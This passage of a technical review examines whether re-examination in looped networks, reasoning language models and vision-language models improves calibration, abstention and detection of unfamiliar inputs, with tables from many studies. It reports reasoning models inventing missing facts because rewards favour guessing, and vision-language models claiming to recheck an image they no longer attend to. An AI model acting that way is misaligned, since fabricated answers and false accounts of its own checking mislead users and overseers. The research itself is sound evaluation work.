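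The model has no halting unit. Its certainty at each tick is 1 minus the entropy of its label probabilities, with the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each training image, the loss is the average of the prediction loss at two ticks, the one where that loss is lowest and the one where certainty is highest. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss whenever it occurs, and the model does not have to wait until the last tick to answer.

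Users can add a stopping rule afterwards by setting the level of certainty at which the model stops. The model labelled 72% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, and it reached a certainty of 0.5 within 20 ticks on every image. With the level set at 0.8, it needed fewer than ten ticks for most images and up to 50 for some, and for roughly a fifth it never reached that level. A system could decline to answer on those images, although setting a certainty level does not guarantee any particular error rate.

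Darlow and colleagues also report very good calibration. They measure confidence in an answer as the probability of the chosen label, averaged over the ticks so far. If that probability is 0.3 for ten ticks and 0.99 for the other 40, the average is 0.85, while a label that stays at 0.99 throughout averages 0.99. Like the measure of Goetschalckx and colleagues, this average reflects how long the network's output stayed uncertain. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the Continuous Thought Machine was better calibrated than a feedforward network, a standard recurrent network, and people, whose calibration was estimated from many people's labels. Its average uncertainty also followed a similar trend to people's response times.

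### A shared schedule of attention

As its attention moves, the network seems to be checking the parts of a picture it is unsure about. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) tested how far that is true, using the released ImageNet model and 1,000 validation images, one from each class. The model computes its stored features once and never reads the raw picture again, so later ticks cannot recover what the feedforward stage discarded.

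Hannagan then altered the queries. In one test, each image received the queries the model had produced for a different image at the same ticks. In another, the query stayed at its first value, which is the same for all images because every run starts from the same state. In a third, all regions received equal weight.

| Query | Accuracy | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|
| The image's own | 72.3% | |
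| Another image's | 67.5% | −7% |
| Fixed at its first value | 48.0% | −34% |
| None, all regions weighted equally | 14.5% | −80% |

Attention matters, and so does changing the query from tick to tick, but the changes are largely the same for every image. At each tick, the average query over many images produced almost the same attention pattern as an image's own query (a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). Hannagan could also predict the next pattern almost perfectly by adding the average change for that tick to the current query. In two smaller models, trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, swapping or fixing the queries made practically no difference.

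The model compares a shared query with each picture's features, so the same query can direct attention to different places in different pictures. A query that responds to eyes, for example, would direct attention to them wherever they were. But the list of things the model looks for is mostly fixed, and looking again where needed would require a list that changes with what the model has found so far. The 7% loss is consistent with some adjustment to the individual image, though far less than the videos suggest.

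This finding covers one trained model and one kind of task. Darlow and colleagues also trained a Continuous Thought Machine to list the moves that lead through a maze, and that model's attention followed the route. When they ran it for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention continued along the route past the last move it had learned to report. The route differs from maze to maze, so a fixed schedule of attention would help little. A search that depends on the image may not help in classifying familiar photographs.

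Hannagan swapped queries only between familiar images, so the experiment does not show what the model does with an unfamiliar one. If an unfamiliar image made its queries depart from the common schedule, the size of the departure could be a warning signal. It would be easy to compute because the schedule is regular. If the queries still followed the schedule, the model would work through its list and report the best match without this signal.

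### What makes certainty rise

Certainty rises over the ticks for most images, which Darlow and colleagues describe as the model becoming more certain "as it reasons". But Hannagan found that much of the rise comes from growth in the model's scores. The synchronisation values build up during the run, and the scores computed from them grow too. Larger scores give more extreme probabilities even if their proportions stay the same. For example, scores of 1 and 0 for two labels give the first a probability of 0.73, while scores of 5 and 0 give it 0.99. This has the same effect as temperature scaling with a temperature that falls at every tick.

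When Hannagan rescaled the scores to the same overall size at every tick, entropy no longer fell, and the model's output was nearly as confident at the first tick as at the last. Another test froze the neurons' activity after the fourth tick but let the synchronisation values keep accumulating. Counting the same state repeatedly made the output more confident, with even lower entropy at the end of the run than normal, but accuracy dropped from 73% to 28%.

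The later ticks are still useful in a normal run because the model revises its answers. The leading label differed from the final one for 38% of images after four ticks and for 12% after 16. But much of the certainty that a stopping rule would rely on comes with running more ticks. The scores probably also grow for an unfamiliar image, since much of the model's activity is common to all images. If so, that image may pass a certainty threshold after enough ticks even if no label fits.

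The model can still be well calibrated on familiar images, because training can match the growth of its scores to its accuracy on them, but that match may not hold on other images. Darlow and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet validation images and on CIFAR-10, each time with a model trained on the same dataset. There appears to be no published test of the model's calibration under distribution shift. Such a test could use blurred photographs of known classes, to see whether averaging over ticks keeps confidence in line with falling accuracy, and photographs of new classes, to see whether certainty rises more slowly when no label is right.

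## Second looks in language and vision-language models

The Continuous Thought Machine re-examines an image through its internal activity, whereas a large language model usually re-examines a problem in writing. It produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text so far, so a model that writes out its working before answering feeds its earlier results back in. Developers now train many models to do this at length. These reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" and return to an earlier step. Testing whether this re-examination reveals unfamiliar inputs is harder than with image classifiers, because it is hard to find an input that is certainly unfamiliar to a language model.

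### What counts as unfamiliar

A digit classifier has a definite training set, and a researcher can easily find pictures outside it. A large language model's training data covers much of the public internet, and the companies behind the leading models don't publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it included a given question or one much like it. Even with the full data, it would be unclear which questions are out of distribution. For example, a question about an obscure beetle may appear nowhere in the data, although hundreds of pages describe the beetle's relatives. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) add that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are well defined for classifiers but don't easily cover the range of questions people ask a language model.

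Researchers therefore use stand-ins, most often questions that have no answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics, or what dose of a drug to give a dog at "5mg/kg" when its weight isn't given. Such questions are usually ordinary in form. More training data would not supply the dog's weight, so the uncertainty isn't epistemic by the retraining test of Mukhoti and colleagues. Questions with false premises, such as how fast winged leopards fly, are even less like unfamiliar inputs, because a model needs to know about leopards to spot the mistake.

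Questions about events after training come closer to being out of distribution, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two versions of a current affairs quiz, one from before the models' training data ended and one from after, and counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. But the wording of such a question doesn't show that its answer has changed, and the model has already learned the old one.

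Rare subjects are closest to the ordinary meaning of out of distribution, but researchers without access to the training data can only guess which subjects are rare. Invented subjects avoid this problem. One dataset in AbstentionBench has questions about both real and fictional species and supplies facts about related species. But the correct response depends on whether those facts are sufficient, not on whether the species is new. A model could do well on all these tests and still answer confidently about a subject that rarely appeared in its training data.

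### Longer reasoning, checking and looking again

"Thinking again" often refers to one of three operations. Longer reasoning adds text between the question and the answer. In self-checking, the model or a second copy of it receives a finished answer and judges it. In returning to the input, the model uses the question, document or image again, either by attending to it or by requesting a crop. Energy-based transformers and looped models also repeat their processing, but within a single prediction, and they leave no text to inspect.

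A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, turns an image into tokens that stay available at every later step. Bansal and colleagues call this continued access to the input "recall". But the model can also continue from its own description of the image, so researchers have to measure whether it uses the image again.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Pointing out a false premise or asking for a missing detail counts as abstaining. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

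To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two ordinary models with the reasoning models that developers had trained from them.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

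Accuracy rose slightly, while recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Recall fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had covered. Some problems in these subjects were ordinary exam questions with the background information removed, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts.

The researchers also cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, accuracy improved, but abstention stayed about the same on one set of arithmetic problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 has a setting for reasoning effort. Its recall on science questions was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, and it barely changed on two sets of mathematics problems. More reasoning therefore did not consistently reduce or increase abstention within a single model.

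The reward used in training seems to be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the versions of the model Tülu 3 that its developers released after each training stage. Abstention fell after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program confirms are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining.

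The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Instructions describing when to abstain raised recall, which also suggests that the models already had some of the information they needed.

### Better-calibrated confidence

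Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They asked six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts to answer questions and rate their confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure. On trivia questions, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version, although their accuracy was almost the same.

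Yoon and colleagues then asked each model for an answer and a confidence level before it began reasoning and at ten points along the way. Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models. The ordinary models, which also wrote out steps, showed no consistent trend. To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited the text and gave it back to the model. The table shows the results on trivia questions. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

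| Reasoning given back to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered most. With only the steps that supported its final answer, the model was slightly worse calibrated than with no reasoning. Removing expressions of doubt made it overconfident but improved the ranking of its answers by confidence, because it then almost always gave either 95%, for answers that were mostly right, or 65%, for answers that were mostly wrong. A threshold between these two levels would have worked well even though the percentages were inaccurate.

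Giving ordinary models three examples of this style of reasoning also improved their calibration. Adding "Wait" to force reasoning models to continue did not reliably help. The reasoning models rarely reported confidence below 55%. On a harder set of questions, where the Qwen version got about half right, its calibration error was still 0.195.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested whether more reasoning helps a system choose which questions to answer. They gave two reasoning models, R1-32B and s1-32B, 30 hard competition math problems and limited their reasoning to between 500 and 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait". They used the probability the model assigned to its answer as its confidence, and discarded answers with confidence below 0.5 or 0.95.

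With no threshold, accuracy rose as the limit increased. With the high threshold, accuracy among the answered problems could fall, because the models became confident enough to answer more of them. Suppose a model answers only 5 problems with little reasoning and gets them all right, then answers 15 with more reasoning and gets 13 right. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 87%, but it solves 8 more problems.

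A score that penalises mistakes takes both effects into account. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth giving when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. With a penalty of 20, which Jurayj and colleagues use to represent high stakes, the chance has to exceed 95%. At a penalty of 1, using the 0.95 threshold scored much better than answering every problem. The models gained about equally from more reasoning when they answered every problem, but with the threshold, R1-32B did much better than the other model at large token limits. However, the test is small, with each problem making up 3.3% of it, and it had no unanswerable problems.

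### How both results can hold

Yoon et al. and Jurayj et al. measured confidence on questions with known answers, whereas AbstentionBench measures abstention recall on questions where a definite answer is inappropriate. A model can be well calibrated on answerable questions and still be just as confident on unanswerable ones.

A model can also report low confidence and still answer, so a stated confidence level helps only if something acts on it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested models on questions about long documents, including some questions made unanswerable by hiding or altering the evidence. By default, GPT-5 abstained on 2% of the unanswerable questions. When the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention, this rose to 59%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell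 only from 63% to 62%. The researchers chose the cutoff on the same data, and it worked much less well for Qwen 2.5, but GPT-5's ratings clearly contained information that its default answers did not use.

Reasoning can therefore make confidence more accurate while training makes a model more inclined to answer. A system that applies its own threshold to the confidence could benefit from the improved accuracy and avoid some of the added inclination to answer. But these experiments don't show that confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, as it would have to for the threshold to catch them.

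### Guessing rates in late 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, tests models' factual knowledge and measures how often each model guessed instead of declining on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In the late-2026 tests, some leading models usually declined such questions, while others often guessed.

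Such large differences show that a capable model need not have a high guessing rate. They don't show the effect of reasoning effort, because the models also differ in size, training data and training rewards. Isolating that effect would require running one model at several effort settings on the same questions. A low guessing rate can also be misleading on its own. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a model that answers more questions correctly is left with harder ones on which to guess or decline.

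### Abstaining partway through

A system need not wait for the final answer before giving up. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, estimate the chance of success after every token. If $x$ is the question and $y_{1:t}$ the text written so far, the estimate is

$$V_t = \Pr[\text{final answer correct} \mid x, y_{1:t}],$$

and the system abstains as soon as $V_t$ falls below a value $r$, which represents how useful it is to pass the question to a person or a stronger model. If $r$ is 0.6 and the estimates run 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the system stops at the third.

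A small network called a probe computes the estimate from the language model's internal state. To train it, the researchers let the model finish many solutions and labelled every point in each solution by whether that solution's final answer was correct. They tested the method on two small language models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, with school arithmetic and much harder olympiad problems. The table shows accuracy on the olympiad problems. The middle column gives the best result from rules that decide only once, either before the reasoning starts or after 100 tokens.

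| Model | Answering everything | One decision, 10% coverage | Decision at every token, 10% coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The reasoning contained information about whether it would succeed that was not available at the start. But even when Phi-3 answered only a tenth of the problems, its selective risk was 36%. A probe trained on one set of problems also worked well on the other, outperforming every rule that decides only once. The shift between the two sets is a change in difficulty within mathematics, like the shifts to larger mazes and longer strings in earlier experiments.

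Davidov and colleagues used separate examples to set the threshold for a chosen abstention rate, and the actual rate differed from it by about 1.2 percentage points on average. This controls how often the system abstains but does not certify a limit on its errors.

The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, $r$ is 0.6, and the next step will show whether the approach works. Stopping now is worth 0.6. Continuing, and stopping only if the approach fails, is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting. Their proof that the rule beats a single later decision assumes that a poor start cannot recover before that decision.

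### Checking an image without looking at it

Vision-language models also write that they are checking the image again, and Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they actually do. A model first reasoned about a picture, usually a diagram or chart. The researchers then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replaced the picture with a nearly identical one that had a different correct answer, and let the model continue. They built 800 image pairs and tested 15 models. The table gives accuracy for four of them, and the last column gives accuracy when the request to check came in a new user message.

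| Model | Ordinary question | Swap, model's own "check" | Swap, user's request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, ordinary | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The reasoning versions did better on ordinary questions but much worse after a swap. Their own earlier reasoning was largely responsible, since accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of it. The user's request restored most of the lost accuracy even with all of that reasoning kept, so the length of the text does not fully explain the drop.

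Attention to the image rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own statement. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image tokens, the smaller reasoning model's accuracy after a swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is evidence that too little attention to the image caused some of the errors. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in normal use, with attention to the image peaking within the first few tens of tokens and the model then relying increasingly on its own text.

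In ordinary use, a picture doesn't change halfway through a question, and a model's earlier description of it is usually reliable. But when the picture is unfamiliar, that description needs checking. If a model has called an okapi a "horse" and then writes that it has looked again, that statement is poor evidence that it re-examined the picture.

### How rereading can strengthen an error

A model that returns to its own text can also become more confident in a mistake. In most writing, an earlier statement is good evidence about what follows, and a model trained on such writing learns to rely on earlier statements. But the model's own statement about a picture adds no evidence, because the model derived it from the same picture.

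Suppose a model looks at a picture and puts the probability of "horse" at 60% and "okapi" at 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It writes "this is a horse". If it later treats that sentence as independent evidence that is right four times out of five, it multiplies the odds by 4, to 6 to 1, or 86%. Repeating the sentence raises the odds to 24 to 1, or 96%, although the picture has not changed. Hannagan found a similar effect in the Continuous Thought Machine, which became more confident when it counted the same state repeatedly.

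In the ablation by Yoon and colleagues, reasoning that considered alternatives improved calibration, while reasoning that only supported the final answer left the model overconfident. If a model labels an okapi "horse", a sentence such as "okapis also have this shape, so I should look at the legs" can reduce its confidence, but only if the model generates that alternative and then attends to the legs. A model that has never learned about okapis may instead compare horses with donkeys and zebras and become more confident in the wrong answer.

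### Training models to look back

Developers can train a model to look at the image again. *Look-Back* (2025) teaches models to produce a special token that marks a return to the image, and reports consistent gains in reasoning and perception. In *Reflect to Inform* (2026), trained models' attention to the image rises sharply during written reflection, unlike in the models that Shi and colleagues tested. This difference suggests that models neglect the image because of how they are trained, and that the neglect can be reduced.

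Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, measure such returns directly. They add up the share of attention that each new token gives to the image and compare it with the average $b$ over the previous 16 tokens. If the current share is $a$, the strength of the return is

$$z = \frac{\max(a-b,\,0)}{b}.$$

When the share rises from an average of 5% to 8%, $z$ is 0.6. Blocking attention to the image at these peaks reduced accuracy more than blocking it at other moments, and adding artificial peaks to failed attempts corrected some of them. The researchers then changed the training so that tokens leading up to a peak received more credit for a correct final answer. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers agree with the image, one model scored 60.1% before further training, 62.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 66.6% after the modified training.

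The peaks also predicted whether an answer was correct, and measures of the model's uncertainty did not explain this link, so the peaks might serve as a warning signal. But Kang and colleagues compared the trained models on twelve benchmarks, none of which tests calibration or abstention. A model might also return often to an unfamiliar object without learning what it is.

A model's text can match its attention better without the model looking more closely. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) trained models to attend to the regions their reasoning mentions. Performance improved, but mainly because the models changed their text to fit where they already attended, writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions.

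### Crops and missing context

A crop can add detail that the first pass lacked, but it can also remove information the model needs. *RELAY* (2026) describes a system that crops a picture to check a tentative answer. In one case, a close crop of a graph cut off the axis numbers and misled the check. On a test with many charts, checking against the whole picture gave 83.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for close crops.

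Training a model to crop images doesn't automatically teach it when to abstain from answering. *ZoomLynx* (2026) reports 74 cases in which a cropping model should have abstained. The original model abstained in 52 of them, and in 59 after training on examples. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which included no examples of abstaining, reduced this to 44 and raised the number of invented answers from 15 to 30.

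The crops themselves can also provide a confidence score. After each crop, *ViBES* (2026) asks the model whether the information needed to answer is visible, and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no":

$$\psi = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}).$$

The model's confidence is the average over all crops. This score could detect a crop that missed its target. It is less suited to detecting unfamiliar objects, because a crop can show an okapi's markings clearly even if the model can't identify the animal from them.

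### Unanswerable questions about images

Madhusudhan and colleagues also made 253 exam-style image questions unanswerable, for example by covering part of the picture or rewriting the question, and mixed them with 300 answerable ones. They compared a model working alone with a system in which a second copy of the model, the verifier, could accept the first copy's answer or abstain instead. In another version, the verifier could also send the answer back for revision, with up to three rounds.

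| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct when answerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: abstains when unanswerable | GPT-5: correct when answerable | GPT-5: abstains when unanswerable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 61% | 1% | 68% | 5% |
| One check | 38% | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| Up to three rounds | 39% | 78% | 59% | 46% |

Checking greatly increased abstention, including on many answerable questions. Extra rounds reduced abstention in both models, perhaps because each revision gave the model another chance to produce an acceptable answer. The subject of the extra reasoning evidently mattered more than its amount. Asking a model working alone to reason step by step made almost no difference, but when instructed to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 63% of the unanswerable questions and answered 64% of the answerable ones correctly.

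Abstention also depended on the kind of problem. With instructions that discouraged wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 79% of questions rewritten to ask for something unavailable, but on only 26% of those where part of the picture was hidden or cropped away. It tended to abstain when the question itself was clearly defective, but to fill in missing details when only the picture was incomplete. An unfamiliar object is more like the incomplete picture, since neither the question nor the picture need look defective.

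Good abstention on such questions may not require a second look. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trained a simple classifier on the scores that a small vision-language model gives to possible first tokens of its answer. With a threshold chosen to preserve correct answers, the classifier abstained correctly on 74% of unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers. A method that retrained the model to abstain reached 65% and lost 62. At its default threshold, the same classifier lost 298 correct answers.

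## Whether the gain comes from looking again

A looped network may detect unfamiliar inputs better for reasons that have little to do with looking again. Four loops take about four times as much computation as one, and using that computation for extra layers might help just as much. Researchers also tend to train looped networks differently, for instance by training them to give a correct answer after every loop, and the same training might help a feedforward network. Or the loops may have improved the network's features during training, in which case the benefit would remain with the loops switched off.

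Suppose an ordinary network detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.80 and a looped one with 0.90. If the looped network still reaches 0.88 in a single pass, training accounts for 0.08 of the gain and running the loops for only 0.02. A system could then use a single pass with little loss in detection performance.

### Training with feedback and running without it

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for accuracy in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*. They started with VGG16, a sixteen-layer feedforward classifier, and added three feedback loops, each running from one stage of the network to the stage before. They also added lateral connections between units within a stage. The first pass used neither, and each later pass added a correction based on the previous pass. They trained the network on ImageNet photographs with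 four rounds of feedback, then tested it with and without those rounds.

| Test images | VGG16 | Trained with loops, run without | Trained with loops, run with four rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean photographs | 71.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Noise, level 40% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| Noise, level 50% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Small changes designed to cause errors | 42.5% | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Partly covered vehicles | 34.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

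At the highest noise level, the network kept 96% of its gain when it ran without loops. A network trained with one round of feedback did almost as well there, at 17.9%. Yan and colleagues looked for the cause in clusters of internal activity that correspond to parts of objects, such as eyes or wheels. Training with feedback hardly changed which clusters mattered for recognition, but patches of a noisy image more often fell in the same cluster as their clean versions, even on the first pass.

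The result depended on the kind of loop. In the version with only lateral connections, accuracy at the highest noise level was 15.1% without running the loops and 16.0% with them running. In the version with only feedback between stages, it was 11.3% without running the loops and 16.1% with them running. This second version was worse than plain VGG16 until the loops ran, so its whole gain over VGG16 came from running them.

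The researchers compared their model with standard VGG16, so some of the gain may reflect extra training. Every test image belonged to a known class, and they measured accuracy but not the detection of unfamiliar images.

There appears to be no direct replication, and results from other networks differ. One of the Ouro language models, which was trained with loops throughout, did far better with two loops than with one. This may be because VGG16 was already a complete classifier before loops were added, while Ouro learned to spread its computation over several loops. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) uses the same kind of test on models that call software tools. It keeps the weights fixed and varies the number of loops from one to four in Ouro, and from one to eight in two ordinary language models converted to use loops. This separates the effect of running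 the loops from the effect of training with them, but it doesn't show whether a gain comes from looping or from the extra computation.

### Adding loops to a finished network

Another way to rule out better features as the source of the gain is to train the forward connections first, freeze them, and then add loops. The first pass is then identical with and without loops. Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani (2022) did this in *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies than task-trained ones*, using a four-layer network trained to read clean handwritten digits. They compared feedback from the second layer to the first with lateral connections inside the first layer, and made two versions of each.

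The new feedback and lateral connections each had a version trained to classify digits degraded by noise, blur, low contrast or occlusion. In the other versions, which copied ideas from biology, the feedback connections learned to predict the first layer's activity on clean digits, and the lateral ones followed a fixed rule in which active units suppress their more distant neighbours. The network ran for three time steps.

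All four versions improved recognition of degraded digits, but random connections did not. Since the forward connections never changed, this gain came from processing at the time of use. The two biological versions had not trained on degraded digits, so some of the benefit extended to changes absent from training. However, predictive feedback helped significantly only with noise and blur, and the suppression rule worked best on blur.

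Training affected how the connections behaved more than wiring did. The feedback and lateral connections trained on degraded digits helped with the same kinds of damage, made similar mistakes and changed the first layer's activity in similar ways. Each behaved more like the other than like the biological version with the same wiring. Predictive feedback, the biological version of feedback, moved the first layer's response to a noisy digit closer to its response to the clean one. The trained connections mostly moved it further away, yet the later layers still ended up closer to their clean responses. A detector's measurement of how far the first layer's response moved, or in which direction, could therefore mean different things in two networks with the same wiring. Lindsay and colleagues tested only small networks on digits, and every image had a correct label.

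Repetition can also do harm if a network wasn't trained for it. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tested every possible range of consecutive layers in Gemma2-2B, an ordinary language model, using three loops and no retraining. Accuracy fell in every case, sometimes almost to chance. The paper attributes this to looping, which gives layers activity unlike anything they received in training. If so, the loops create a distribution shift inside the network, and a monitor of internal activity could raise an alarm on familiar text.

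*From Growing to Looping* (2026), however, reports that repeating the middle layers at inference consistently improved reasoning results in models that had gained layers during training. Training can evidently prepare a network for repetition, so a fair test of loops needs a network prepared to run both with and without them.

### The same depth without loops

Unrolling lets us examine the question of extra computation by comparing two networks. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) describes a language model that stores 28 blocks of layers and runs through all of them four times, for 112 block operations. Another design runs 8 blocks once, the next 12 eight times, and the last 8 once, also for a total of $8 + 12 \times 8 + 8 = 112$. Both store 730 million weights but apply 2.9 billion in a full run, counting repeated uses.

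A feedforward model with 112 separate blocks could copy either of them exactly by giving the right blocks identical weights. It could also copy any warning signal. For example, if the looped model compares its state after the first and second rounds, the feedforward model can compare its states after blocks 28 and 56. The loops do save memory. At two bytes per weight, the looped model takes about 1.5 gigabytes and the feedforward model takes about 5.8.

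This equivalence concerns what the two kinds of network can compute, and training might not find the same solution in both. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte suggest that a network with fewer weights may generalise better from limited data. They also cite an experiment in which Liao and Poggio made layers of a deep feedforward image classifier share weights, which makes it equivalent to a recurrent network. The restricted network had far fewer weights but did about as well as the unrestricted version. But not every deep network can be compressed this way, because its layers may need to do different things.

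Even experiments that use one set of weights need to control for the extra computation. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues usually improved detection by adding a second pass through their autoencoder, but this roughly doubled the autoencoder's work in each of the 20 runs used to compute a score. A stricter comparison would have used 40 single-pass runs. *ZigZag* also needs two passes, so it should be compared with the best detector that uses two ordinary passes.

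### What a single pass can detect

Many detectors use only information that an ordinary forward pass already produces. The simplest is ordinary confidence. The energy score uses the raw scores $s_k$ from which the network computes its probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

The energy score is different from the energy of predictive coding networks, despite the name. For three labels, the raw scores (5, 1, 1) and (2, −2, −2) both give the first label a probability of 0.96, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Their energies are −5.0 and −2.0, and the second input looks more suspicious because its energy is higher. Energy can therefore flag a scribble that only weakly resembles a 3 but resembles nothing else.

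Other detectors compare the network's internal features for an input with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the average features of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training examples.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 methods under common conditions. It divides unfamiliar images into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other small photographs of objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the test collections are grouped by how difficult they were for detectors. The table gives the average AUROC for each group. The methods listed include ASH, which removes much of the activity in a late layer before computing a score.

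| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. A re-examination signal that beat confidence on one dataset would therefore be weak evidence that looking again helps, since several scores that need little compute do that too.

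Changes to training can improve detection without any loops. On ImageNet, AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each photograph, raised the AUROC of ASH on the near group from 0.782 to 0.822. *RankOOD* (2026) trains a classifier to rank all the labels in a typical order for each class, so that a picture of an airplane produces a predictable second choice, third choice and so on. Unfamiliar pictures tend to break this order. The training improved detection with every score tested, including confidence and energy, so the objective accounted for most of the gain. Researchers who compared a looped network trained with a new objective to a standard classifier could easily mistake such a gain for a benefit of looping.

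*RankOOD* averaged an AUROC of 0.854 on near groups across three sets of familiar images, the highest among methods that don't train on examples of unfamiliar images. The best method that does train on them reached 0.893. Near groups remain difficult. In a test with 200 classes of familiar photographs, the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. *RankOOD* then wrongly flagged 39% of the familiar photographs when the unfamiliar images came from NINCO, and 61% when they came from SSB-hard, another collection of unseen classes.

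Features from broader training can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and compares each picture with descriptions of classes outside the familiar set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method's AUROC was 0.918 against the similar photographs in CIFAR-100 and almost 1 against handwritten digits. CLIP has probably learned about many of the "unfamiliar" classes, so this task is easier than detecting something it has never encountered.

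The main comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues includes no recurrent network, and neither do the 35 baselines in *RankOOD* or the methods compared in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). OpenOOD (2022), the benchmark's code repository, lists only convolutional and transformer designs. One entry, SHE, takes its formula from a recurrent memory but evaluates that formula only once.

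ODIN is the closest entry to a second look. It classifies an image, changes the pixels slightly to make the top label more probable, and classifies the changed image. This meets the definition of re-examination because the first answer determines the change. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.748 for the near group and 0.895 for the far group, practically the same as the energy score from a single pass. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than plain confidence on both groups.

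### Predicting the next layer

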